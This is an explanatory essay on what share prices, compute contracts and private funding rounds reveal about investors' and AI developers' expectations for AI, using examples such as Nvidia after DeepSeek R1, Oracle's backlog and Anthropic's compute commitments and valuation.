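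Adjusting for common influences on share returns reduces the 1.7% to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. The same companies outperformed by about 0.34% a week even when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases. Either investors learn about AI gradually, from customers and earnings reports as well as launches, or something else was raising these share prices throughout the period.

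Some evidence suggests that share prices contain real information about how AI affects companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) does a similar exercise with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software. It measures each company's exposure just before Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Over the next six months, growth in job postings was 4.7% lower at companies that were one standard deviation more exposed. Before the release, exposure had no clear relationship with hiring. Investors therefore seem to have partly identified which companies would hire less, which supports the idea that AI replaces some labour.

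### Nvidia and DeepSeek: when better AI lowers a supplier's price

An advance in AI may not help Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, because it can reduce the number of chips needed for each task. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million *tokens* (pieces of text) that R1 produced, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1-preview model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026). DeepSeek said that training the underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while others estimated $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, most of which the company had reported itself.

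Whether cheaper AI helps or hurts a chipmaker depends on how much more of it people use. Say that each task needs only 1/k as much computing as before and that its price falls in proportion. Let ε (epsilon) be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The number of tasks is then multiplied by k^ε, and the total computing needed by

k^ε / k = k^(ε−1)

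With a tenfold saving and ε = 0.7, people run five times as many tasks and need half as many chips. With ε = 1.3, they run twenty times as many tasks and need twice as many chips. A fall of 17% would be explained if investors saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's future profits would be half what they had expected, and otherwise expected no change.

This is only one explanation for Nvidia's fall. The table compares how other prices should have moved under several explanations with Taboga's figures for 24–27 January and NBC DFW's figures for suppliers of data-centre equipment and services.

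| What investors may have concluded | What other prices should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing faster than expected | AI-related shares rise, including chipmakers | The SOX index of chipmakers fell 9.1% |
| AI needs less computing | Chipmakers fall, while big buyers of chips hold steady or rise | Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2% |
| Chinese developers will take profits from US ones | US owners of AI models fall and Chinese technology companies rise | Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%; Alibaba rose 2.9% and Tencent 1.4% |
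| Lenders will cut back on funding data centres | Builders with heavy debts fall, and insuring their debt costs more | Dell, Oracle and Super Micro fell at least 8.7% |

Lower demand for computing fits the share-price moves best, because companies that buy many chips did much better than those that sell them. The moves in Alphabet and the Chinese companies also fit a shift in who earns the profits. Share prices alone can't separate financing risk from lower demand, since both would hurt data-centre companies. The prices of bonds and default insurance would help, because any fall in expected profits hurts shareholders, but lenders lose only if the borrower gets into serious trouble.

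Nvidia's shares fell surprisingly late, a week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and the month after it published its training-cost figure. Taboga notes market commentary that prices moved only after outside analyses and adoption data had circulated. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the event to 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. The study chose that date partly because of the market reaction, which is reasonable for research on public attention. This method would be circular in a study of share prices, because choosing the day of the crash guarantees finding a large effect.

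In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another open-weight model close to the best available. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5% over Taboga's window, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. The largest falls were at two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Kimi K3 cost 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run through a standard set of tests, but over three times as much as some slightly weaker models. Investors therefore had less reason to expect lower chip demand and more reason to expect competition among developers.

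Taboga doesn't adjust these returns for the wider market, and the July window also included a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The comparison is still informative, because a war would not obviously hurt Zhipu AI far more than Alibaba (−0.7%) or Tencent (−1.3%), which also develop AI models but have other large businesses.

According to Taboga, demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, and use of both open and closed models grew. The fear that efficiency would reduce chip demand now looks mistaken, at least over that period, though it may have been reasonable in January 2025 to give it some probability.

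### Oracle's backlog

Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing capacity, published its results after the market closed on 9 September 2025. Its *backlog*, contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, had risen 359% in a year to $455 billion, according to its press release. The next day its shares rose almost 36%, although revenue and profit had missed expectations (SiliconANGLE, *Oracle's stock makes biggest single-day gain in 26 years*, 2025). *Oracle Stock Rockets 36% to Best Day Since 1992* (Li, 2025) reports that Oracle expected revenue from its cloud infrastructure to reach $18 billion that financial year and $32 billion the next.

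The rise added about $240 billion to Oracle's market value. The backlog had grown by about $356 billion over the year, but Oracle would have to pay for buildings, chips and electricity out of that revenue. At an assumed 20% margin, the additional contracts would bring in about $71 billion of profit over their full term, before discounting. Investors were therefore probably counting on high margins, or on many more contracts to follow.

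Other prices could help explain what investors had learned:

- If they had become more optimistic about demand for AI in general, chipmakers and rival cloud companies should also have risen.
- If they thought Oracle was taking business from its rivals, the rivals should have fallen.
- If they expected computing to become cheaper, Oracle's costs would fall, but so might the prices it could charge. Chipmakers' shares should then have done worse than those of AI users.
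- If they were less worried about how Oracle would finance its expansion, its bonds should have risen and insurance against its default should have become cheaper.

The last of these became more important as the year went on. By mid-December, Oracle's shares were below their price before the jump, even though its backlog had grown to $523 billion. The shares fell about 11% on 11 December, after Oracle raised its planned capital spending for the financial year to about $50 billion. The cost of insuring its debt had also risen sharply during the autumn, and much of the backlog reportedly depended on one customer, OpenAI. The decline looks more like a sign of growing concern about debt and OpenAI's ability to pay than of lower expectations for AI use, but the two are hard to separate completely because OpenAI's ability to pay depends on how much people use its products.

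The shares and the backlog moved in opposite directions, so an analyst using them to measure expected AI growth would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two.

### Software companies and Anthropic's workplace tools

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in software and data companies fell sharply in the United States and Europe. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, was down nearly 18% at one point, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

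The fall in Thomson Reuters' shares had other possible causes besides Anthropic's release. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* reports that an analyst at National Bank of Canada had cut his target price from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week, and that the shares had already fallen nearly 50% in a year. But Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues cite research by Green, Li and Papanikolaou that found companies did worse around the launch if their products were easier to deliver digitally, which one analyst's opinion of Thomson Reuters would not explain.

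The obvious explanation is that profit is moving from software companies to AI developers. A law firm that pays for research software might now pay an AI developer instead. We could test this by checking whether AI developers became more valuable as software companies' shares fell. Anthropic was not yet listed, so it had no daily share price. Its valuation in private funding rounds rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, according to figures collected by Peterson, but a rise over five months can't be tied to one product. We could also check the shares of companies that buy a lot of software, which should rise if competition lowers software prices.

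Faster AI progress may well have prompted the fall in software shares, because investors would have had little to fear from a tool that didn't work. But if they had expected the tool to help most businesses, software companies should have gained too, as many analysts had predicted. Cheaper AI would reduce software companies' costs, so it could explain the fall only if it also helped their competitors. If financing risk was the cause, it should have mattered most for software companies with large debts, and their loans should have lost value along with their shares.

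On 24 February, Anthropic announced new plug-ins that connected to existing products from companies such as Salesforce and FactSet instead of bypassing them. Software shares rose but did not recover all their losses. The rise supports the view that investors cared about who would earn the profits, since the plug-ins gave software companies a larger role without making AI less capable.

However, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined that date more systematically and found that trading volume roughly doubled among the service companies that AI agents might displace, but also doubled in the control group. Either the controls were more exposed to AI than intended, or something else was making investors trade.

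Share prices can also fall without any new product. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that a widely read post by Citrini Research helped trigger a sell-off. The post described how AI could destroy many companies' business models, and its writers called it a scenario, not a forecast. It may have made investors think about a risk they had overlooked, or expect other investors to sell. An event study would measure the fall in prices but could not show which of these explanations was right.

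After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, publishing and information companies were among those whose shares gained, and investors seem to have rewarded companies whose employees' work AI could do. By February 2026, AI had become much more capable, but some of the same kinds of company were losing value because AI might do that work for their customers directly.

### What a reaction measures

A share-price reaction also depends on what investors expected beforehand. Suppose a company will be worth $110 billion if its next model succeeds and $100 billion if it doesn't. If investors think success is 80% likely, they will already value the company at $108 billion. Success would then raise the share price by less than 2%, even though it makes the company worth 10% more than failure would. Failure would lower the price by over 7%. A good but widely expected model can therefore cause almost no reaction,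 and a fairly good one can cause a fall if investors expected better.

For the same reason, the direction of a reaction is weak evidence of how much total growth investors expect. Investors who lower their forecast of one company's growth from 60% a year to 50% will sell its shares, and those who raise their forecast for another from 5% to 8% will buy, even though the first company is still expected to grow much faster.

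Nvidia was still worth about $2.9 trillion after its share price fell on 27 January 2025. Investors had lowered their expectations for its profits, but they could have continued to expect AI to grow very quickly. They may even have expected people to use more AI than before, at a lower cost and with less of the money going to Nvidia.

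## Compute contracts: what commitments show about the buyer's expectations

A developer that orders computing capacity for 2029 may have to pay for it even if the customers never arrive, so its orders should be some evidence of how much AI it expects people to use. To infer a forecast from an order, we need to know how much of the order the developer is obliged to pay for and how cautious it was when it signed.

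### What binds the buyer

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, which is called a *true-up*. For example, if Anthropic needed only $80 billion of computing over the decade, it would still owe another $30 billion. This is a *take-or-pay* contract, under which the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Mint, Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon commits a material breach.

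When Anthropic and Amazon announced the deal, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported it as more than $100 billion for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Because the dollar figure is a minimum and the capacity figure is a maximum, dividing one by the other doesn't give a price per gigawatt.

A take-or-pay minimum also depends on the supplier delivering the capacity. By early November, Anthropic owed Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion regardless of use, but it pays only as they deliver, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

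Leases can be just as binding. Anthropic is renting chips through the chip designer Broadcom on five-year leases, for about $161.2 billion before interest, and neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. Under US accounting rules, a lease appears on the balance sheet as a debt only once the equipment is available to use. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, so an analyst who looked only at capital spending would have missed nearly all of its expansion.

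The SpaceX contract is much looser. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's May listing documents (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg reported the full value in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Anthropic was firmly committed to only about $3.8 billion, roughly three months of fees.

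Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). On his account, the buyer would be committed to at most nine months of fees, or about $11 billion. He also said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computers back, so the exit right doesn't necessarily show that the buyer doubts its own forecast.

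Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged the deal several times between May and October. Under the new terms, reported in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic would pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic can't leave before the initial periods end in January and March 2027, but after that the 90-day exit applies again. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could end as early as late April and late June 2027. Even nine months at the full rate, from October 2026 to June 2027, would come to about $28 billion, less than a quarter of the $120.5 billion maximum.

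Other contracts bind only if something else happens first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists about $41.3 billion in commitments with the cloud company Lambda, but either side could end $34.9 billion of that if Lambda failed to lease a building in time. The technology analyst Nick Patience says Lambda missed the deadline. He adds that a deal of up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, another small supplier, depends on financing that nobody has yet found.

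Options and letters of intent are weaker still. An option gives the buyer the right to take more capacity but no duty to take it. A letter of intent records a plan to agree on a contract later. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned shareholders that a final agreement might never follow.

### Five totals for one company

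News reports in autumn 2026 put Anthropic's total commitments at between $518 billion and $900.9 billion. The totals differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts and the reports counted different things.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Deals with six suppliers, from a confidential draft of the prospectus | About 80% non-cancellable or owed regardless of use |
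| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 | Payments for the later capacity depend on delivery |
| $657 billion | 26 October | Eight deals with named suppliers | About two thirds in the four firmest contracts; includes SpaceX at its maximum |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | The same eight deals, plus the $125–150 billion | As above, with an estimate added |
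| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045 | Leaves out deals with no fixed sum |

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report republished by CNA, puts the total at "at least" $518 billion. Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion) account for $413.7 billion, or about 80% of the total. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and an expected $20 billion or so for the chipmaker AMD. Despite the "at least", the total could be lower, because it includes the SpaceX contract at its maximum.

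A month later, the deals with named suppliers came to $657 billion. About $53 billion of the increase came from larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google, and $86 billion from Nscale and Lambda, which were not in the earlier total. Adding the capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 gives Tom's Hardware's range, and the upper end of that range matches MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly warns against treating that estimate as a fixed liability.

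*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) dates the $417 billion of commitments to 31 December 2025. That is probably a mistake, since Anthropic's minimum purchases were only about $55 billion then and several of its largest contracts date from 2026.

Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing, then disclosed $895.4 billion in an early November amendment and $900.9 billion on 10 November. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, published a week after the listing, also gives the $900.9 billion total, along with the latest contract figures. Seven large contracts account for about $646 billion if each is counted in full, with SpaceX at its maximum. The other $255 billion or so presumably covers data centres, power, memory chips and smaller suppliers.

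The four firmest contracts, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, now total about $440 billion. That is a safer estimate than $900.9 billion for what Anthropic must pay if demand is weaker than expected, although some of the difference is surely binding too.

### When the money falls due

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). After the first year, that works out at about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. The payments drop after 2030 because Anthropic's chip leases last five years, while some of its power contracts run for twenty. It has not ordered most of the chips that it would need in the 2030s, so the drop doesn't mean that it expects to shrink.

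In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research. At that ratio, $70.7 billion of compute corresponds to $147 billion of revenue, a little more than double the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. The $117 billion a year corresponds to about $244 billion of revenue, which is close to what Anthropic would earn in 2029 if it met its reported forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 and then grew by 28%.

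This comparison is rough. The ratio was only $0.40 in early 2025, and Anthropic warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. Still, the contracts amount to less than 1% of US GDP a year, so they don't require anything like an economic transformation.

Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* reports a more alarming estimate from Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008. He claims that Anthropic's revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027 to meet its commitments. That growth would take revenue past $300 billion a year by the end of 2027, which seems far more than Anthropic would need to make payments of about $117 billion a year from then until 2030. Its staff and other costs would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

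Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or stop paying with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, about 1.5% of what Anthropic had promised its own suppliers. Anthropic's compute contracts therefore reflect its expectations about demand, since customers have not placed matching orders.

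But those expectations may be little more than an extrapolation from current sales. Anthropic's minimum purchases rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026, while its revenue rose from about $9 billion a year (Anthropic 2026) to $46 billion. At both dates, the minimums equaled about six years of revenue. Two data points can't establish that Anthropic scales its orders to its sales, but if it does, an outsider who already knows its revenue learns little from the size of its contracts.

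### How much a buyer should order

Operations researchers call this decision the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who must order copies each morning before knowing how many people will want one. He misses sales if he orders too few and has to throw copies away if he orders too many.

Take the last dollar of computing in Anthropic's order. If customers turn out to need it, Anthropic gains G. If they don't, it loses L. Let F be the probability that demand is low enough for the dollar to go unused. Adding another dollar is worthwhile as long as the expected gain, (1 − F)G, exceeds the expected loss, FL. The best order is the one at which they are equal:

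F = G / (G + L)

With $2.08 of revenue per compute dollar, G is $1.08. If unused computing is worthless, L is $1. Then F = 1.08/2.08 = 52%, and Anthropic should order enough for the 52nd percentile of demand, the level it thinks demand has a 52% chance of staying below. The order is then close to a median forecast, but small changes in the assumptions would shift the percentile a lot.

| Assumption | Gain if needed (G) | Loss if not (L) | Best order covers this percentile of demand |
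|---|---|---|---|
| $2.08 of revenue, unused computing is worthless | $1.08 | $1.00 | 52nd |
| The same, after partner fees and marketing | $0.68 | $1.00 | 40th |
| Anthropic can resell unused computing at half price | $1.08 | $0.50 | 68th |
| Anthropic can buy extra computing later for 50% more | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd |
| Only computing that serves customers counts | $5.84 | $1.00 | 85th |
| Unused computing could bankrupt the company | $1.08 | $9.72 | 10th |

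The fifth row uses Tom's Hardware's figures for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had $16.29 billion in sales and spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers. Most of its other computing spending went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic can postpone research when customers need the computers, it doesn't have to set aside $1 of computing for every $2.08 of sales, and a missed sale costs it much more than the first row implies. But the ratios are averages, and the last dollar of capacity may well earn less than the average one.

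The SpaceX contract lowers L because Anthropic can cancel before paying for years of unused computing. Under the model, the best order is larger when cancelling is cheap, so the same demand forecast could lead to a large cancellable contract or a much smaller binding one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a policy like the one in the last row. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. He said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand falls short. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two months later, he said that a company that had bought too much could go bankrupt if it was wrong about the timing by a single year.

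With a gain of $1.08, the 10th percentile is the best choice only if each unused dollar does nearly ten dollars' worth of damage. That may be realistic for a developer whose shareholders would lose the whole business in a bankruptcy. Anthropic may also order less because it can buy more later. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei said that it tries to "err on the low side and buy more on the spot market", according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. The spot market is where a buyer can get capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price. In the fourth row, this option alone lowers the best order to the 33rd percentile, so the threat of bankruptcy has to explain only the remaining drop to the 10th.

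### What an outsider would infer

Suppose Anthropic thinks its revenue in some future year has a median of $300 billion, and that the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7. The 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so it is

$300 billion × e^(−1.28 × 0.7) ≈ $122 billion

At $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic would commit to about $59 billion of computing. An analyst who multiplies that commitment by 2.08 to estimate the company's median revenue forecast will get $122 billion, which is 59% too low. If Anthropic had ordered for the 52nd percentile of its forecast, it would have committed to about $149 billion.

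We can infer even less from the commitment about the best outcomes. Suppose a second company has a median forecast of $500 billion and a standard deviation of 1.1. Its 10th percentile is also $122 billion, so if it follows the same rule, it commits to the same amount of computing. But it sees a one-in-ten chance of revenue above $2 trillion, compared with about $740 billion for the first company. A cautious buyer's order depends on its bad scenarios, and transformative AI would be among the good ones for revenue, unless it caused human extinction. The buyer could therefore come to expect transformative AI much sooner without changing its firm orders.

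The shortages suggest that Anthropic has been cautious, at least in the sense of not buying too much computing capacity. It told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available capacity. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. The rise in revenue per compute dollar from $0.40 to $2.08 is also consistent with this, because Anthropic had bought that capacity 12 to 18 months earlier and demand then exceeded it.

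However, a company that ordered for its median forecast and was then surprised by demand would look the same, so one good run doesn't show which percentile it planned for. Amodei also had an obvious reason to sound prudent to investors buying Anthropic's shares. And he first mentioned the 10th percentile when Anthropic's minimum purchases were only about $55 billion, so the policy may have loosened since.

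If he meant it literally, both the $244 billion a year that the contracts suggest for 2028 to 2030 and the forecast that Anthropic reportedly gave for 2028 would be pessimistic. It would be odd for a company about to sell shares to give a pessimistic forecast. More likely, Anthropic expects to earn less than $2.08 from each dollar it spends on compute in the future, or he used "10th percentile" loosely to mean careful.

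### Reasons to order too much

Several pressures push orders in the opposite direction. One is *limited liability*, which means a company's owners can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts.

A hypothetical developer with $30 billion commits to $100 billion of computing. It has a 30% chance of earning $208 billion in a boom and a 70% chance of earning nothing. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the bet loses $37.6 billion on average. But the owners gain $11.4 billion on average, because they make $108 billion in a boom and lose only their $30 billion otherwise. Suppliers and lenders lose the other $70 billion if there is no boom. So the owners might sign even if they think the demand will probably never come.

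This fits a small, heavily committed developer better than it fits Anthropic, which has plenty of cash to lose. Still, suppliers have agreed to bear some of the risk. In one $63 billion chip-leasing deal, Broadcom could owe lenders up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stops paying, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Epoch AI explains that promises like this make the debt cheaper because lenders consider Broadcom more likely than Anthropic to pay.

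Competition also inflates compute orders. Amodei has said a capacity shortage could send customers to competitors. Suppose each missed sale costs Anthropic $3 of later profit on top of the $1.08, because the customer doesn't come back. Then G is $4.08, and the best order rises from the 52nd percentile to the 80th. Two developers with the same modest forecast could both order far more than they expect to need, each hoping to win customers the other has to turn away.

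Scarcity has a similar effect. A buyer that expects chips to run out may order early, or ask for more than it needs in case the supplier delivers only part of the order. Asking for too much is much less risky under a letter of intent than under a take-or-pay contract, so the largest and least binding announcements are the most likely to exaggerate demand.

Companies also want to look both confident and careful. When Anthropic announced its expansion with Google and Broadcom, its finance chief called it part of a "disciplined approach" and the company's most significant compute commitment to date. Both descriptions may be true, but they don't help much in working out the forecast behind the order.

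### OpenAI and the cloud companies

These differences matter even more for OpenAI. It expects to share the cost of Stargate, its plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. OpenAI's own obligation is therefore smaller than the project's total, which looks about as large as the first total reported for Anthropic.

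In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. That was 70 years of revenue at OpenAI's rate at the time, about $20 billion a year. A year later, Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments equaled about 13 years of its revenue. OpenAI may have expected faster growth than Anthropic did, but its total apparently also included loose agreements like the Nvidia letter of intent. A buyer's forecast can't be inferred from such agreements, whatever rule it follows when ordering compute. Oracle's backlog, which records commitments from the seller's side, has the same weakness because it reportedly depends on OpenAI.

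The large cloud companies are already spending money, which is stronger evidence than a promise to spend later. According to a Tom's Hardware count, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 after their first-quarter results, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Much of this spending is on chips and buildings that the companies expect to use for years, and they could lose profitable older businesses if they badly misjudge it.

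Cloud providers' capital spending isn't independent of the developers' contracts. When Amazon builds a data centre for Anthropic, the same computers appear in Amazon's capital spending and in Anthropic's commitment. An analyst who treats these as two separate forecasts is counting one forecast twice. Amazon may be trusting Anthropic's promise to pay, with no strong view of its own about how fast AI will grow.

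Capital spending is also imprecise evidence of when companies expect transformative AI. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and a company can reduce next year's budget if demand slows. Chips ordered today will mostly be obsolete within a decade, so a company that expects transformative AI in 2045 has no more reason to buy them than one that expects it never to arrive. Even a company that expects it in 2030 might not spend more this year if power and chip supply already limit how much anyone can build.

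### The telecoms precedent

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers soon needed. Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. The network operators Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, although traffic kept growing and later users filled much of the fibre.

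How much these companies borrowed and spent was fairly reliable evidence of what many of them expected, but it was a poor forecast of when the demand would come. They could not wait for that demand because they had large debts to service.

AI developers have better evidence of demand than the fibre builders did, since customers already want more computing than Anthropic can supply. But they would have less time to recover from a mistake. Fibre can stay useful for decades, so whoever bought it from a bankrupt operator could wait for traffic to catch up. Anthropic's chip leases last five years, so if demand arrived three years late, Anthropic would already have paid most of the rent.

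## Ownership: prices set by few investors or by suppliers

Some of the companies that sell computing capacity to Anthropic also own part of it. Several of them invested before November 2026, when Anthropic was still private and negotiated its share price with a small group of investors. A price set by a few investors, or partly by suppliers, is weaker evidence of what investors in general expect from AI.

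### How a private round sets a price

A private company that needs money negotiates a price per share with one or more *lead investors*, who study its finances. Other investors then buy at that price or decline. The investment firms GIC and Coatue led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, and Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led its May round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

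Investors who think a private company is overpriced generally can't short its shares, and even existing owners may struggle to sell. Before its listing, Anthropic did not allow direct transfers of its shares, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares. The share price therefore depends mostly on investors who are optimistic about the company.

Suppose ten firms estimate a company's value, and their estimates are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 30%. The highest estimate will typically be about 46% too high. The firm that made it only needs to outbid the firm with the second-highest estimate, which will typically be about 30% too high. Experienced investors know this and bid less, so the real bias may be much smaller.

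The *headline value* is the newest share price multiplied by all the company's shares, including those it owes to staff. In May 2026, this was $58.90 × 16.4 billion shares, or $965 billion. (All Anthropic share prices here are adjusted for its ten-for-one split in September 2026.) Anthropic raised only $65 billion in the round, not all of it at $58.90. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* lists about 1.0 billion new shares at that price and 1.6 billion at $2.09 or $5.05. The cheaper shares probably went to investors whose earlier loans converted into shares on old terms. If so, their prices don't indicate Anthropic's value in May, and about $59 billion of purchases, 6% of the headline value, set the price for the whole company.

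### How preferred terms inflate the headline value

If a company sells for a low price, its preferred shareholders can usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If the company does well, preferred shareholders can convert their shares into ordinary ones and take part in the gain.

For example, an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares that convert into 10% of a company, which gives it a headline value of $1 billion. The company will sell for either $1 billion or $200 million, with equal chances. The investor gets $100 million either way, as 10% of the sale in the first case and as a refund in the second. Ignoring discounting, $100 million is a fair price for these shares. But the company is worth only $600 million on average, so the headline value is 67% too high.

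In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) extend this reasoning to 135 US unicorns, private companies with headline values above $1 billion. They use legal filings to work out what each class of shares would receive if the company were sold, closed or listed at any given value. They assume that the company's value moves randomly, with 90% annual volatility, and that the date of the sale or listing is random. They then find the company value at which the newest shares are worth exactly what investors paid for them.

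In the final version of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev find the 48% average overstatement mentioned earlier, which would put a company's fair value about a third below its headline value. Of the 135 companies, 14 had headline values more than double their fair values, and 65 had fair values below $1 billion.

How much a headline value overstates a company's worth depends heavily on the newest investors' terms. For a typical company with a $1 billion headline value, the overstatement is 30% if those investors have a simple right to their money back in a sale. It rises to 56% if they are also guaranteed their money back in a stock-market listing. If they get double their money back in a sale but have no protection in a listing, it is 94%.

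In October 2014, the payments company Square sold preferred shares at $15.46 each, for a headline value of $6 billion. It promised to repay the buyers before everyone else if the company was sold, and to give them at least $18.56 worth of shares for each preferred share if it went public. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that Square was worth only $2.2 billion. Square went public thirteen months later at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the offering, and it had to give the protected investors another $93 million of shares.

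SpaceX is a more extreme example. In August 2008, after several failed launches, it promised new investors twice their money back. Its headline value rose 36% from the previous round, but its fair value fell 67%, according to the model. Anyone relying on headline values would have concluded that investors had become more optimistic.

The method corrects for the investors' protections, but it assumes that they paid a fair price for what they bought. If the lead investor was too optimistic, the company is worth even less than the model's estimate.

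Anthropic's valuation was probably overstated by less than average. Forge Global lists only standard refund rights for Anthropic's preferred shares, and preferred shares usually convert into common shares when a company goes public. Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus four days after announcing the May round, so investors had little reason to expect a cheap sale. Less than six months later, public investors paid $83 for shares without the refund right, 41% more than the May price.

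### Anthropic's share price from 2021 to 2026

The table combines share prices from *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German site AktienCheck, with headline values from Forge Global and annualized revenue figures that AllMind collected from Anthropic's announcements.

| Round | Share price | Headline value | Revenue rate Anthropic reported | Headline value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $0.26 | $0.6 billion | – | – |
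| Early 2023 | $1.12 | $4.0–4.6 billion | – | – |
| March 2024 | $3.00 | $18.4 billion | – | – |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion (in January) | about 62 |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

The share price rose about 230-fold in five years, while the headline value rose about 1,550-fold. The difference comes from new shares, which add to the headline value without making existing shareholders richer. Using the headline value to measure the change in investors' opinions would therefore exaggerate that change almost sevenfold.

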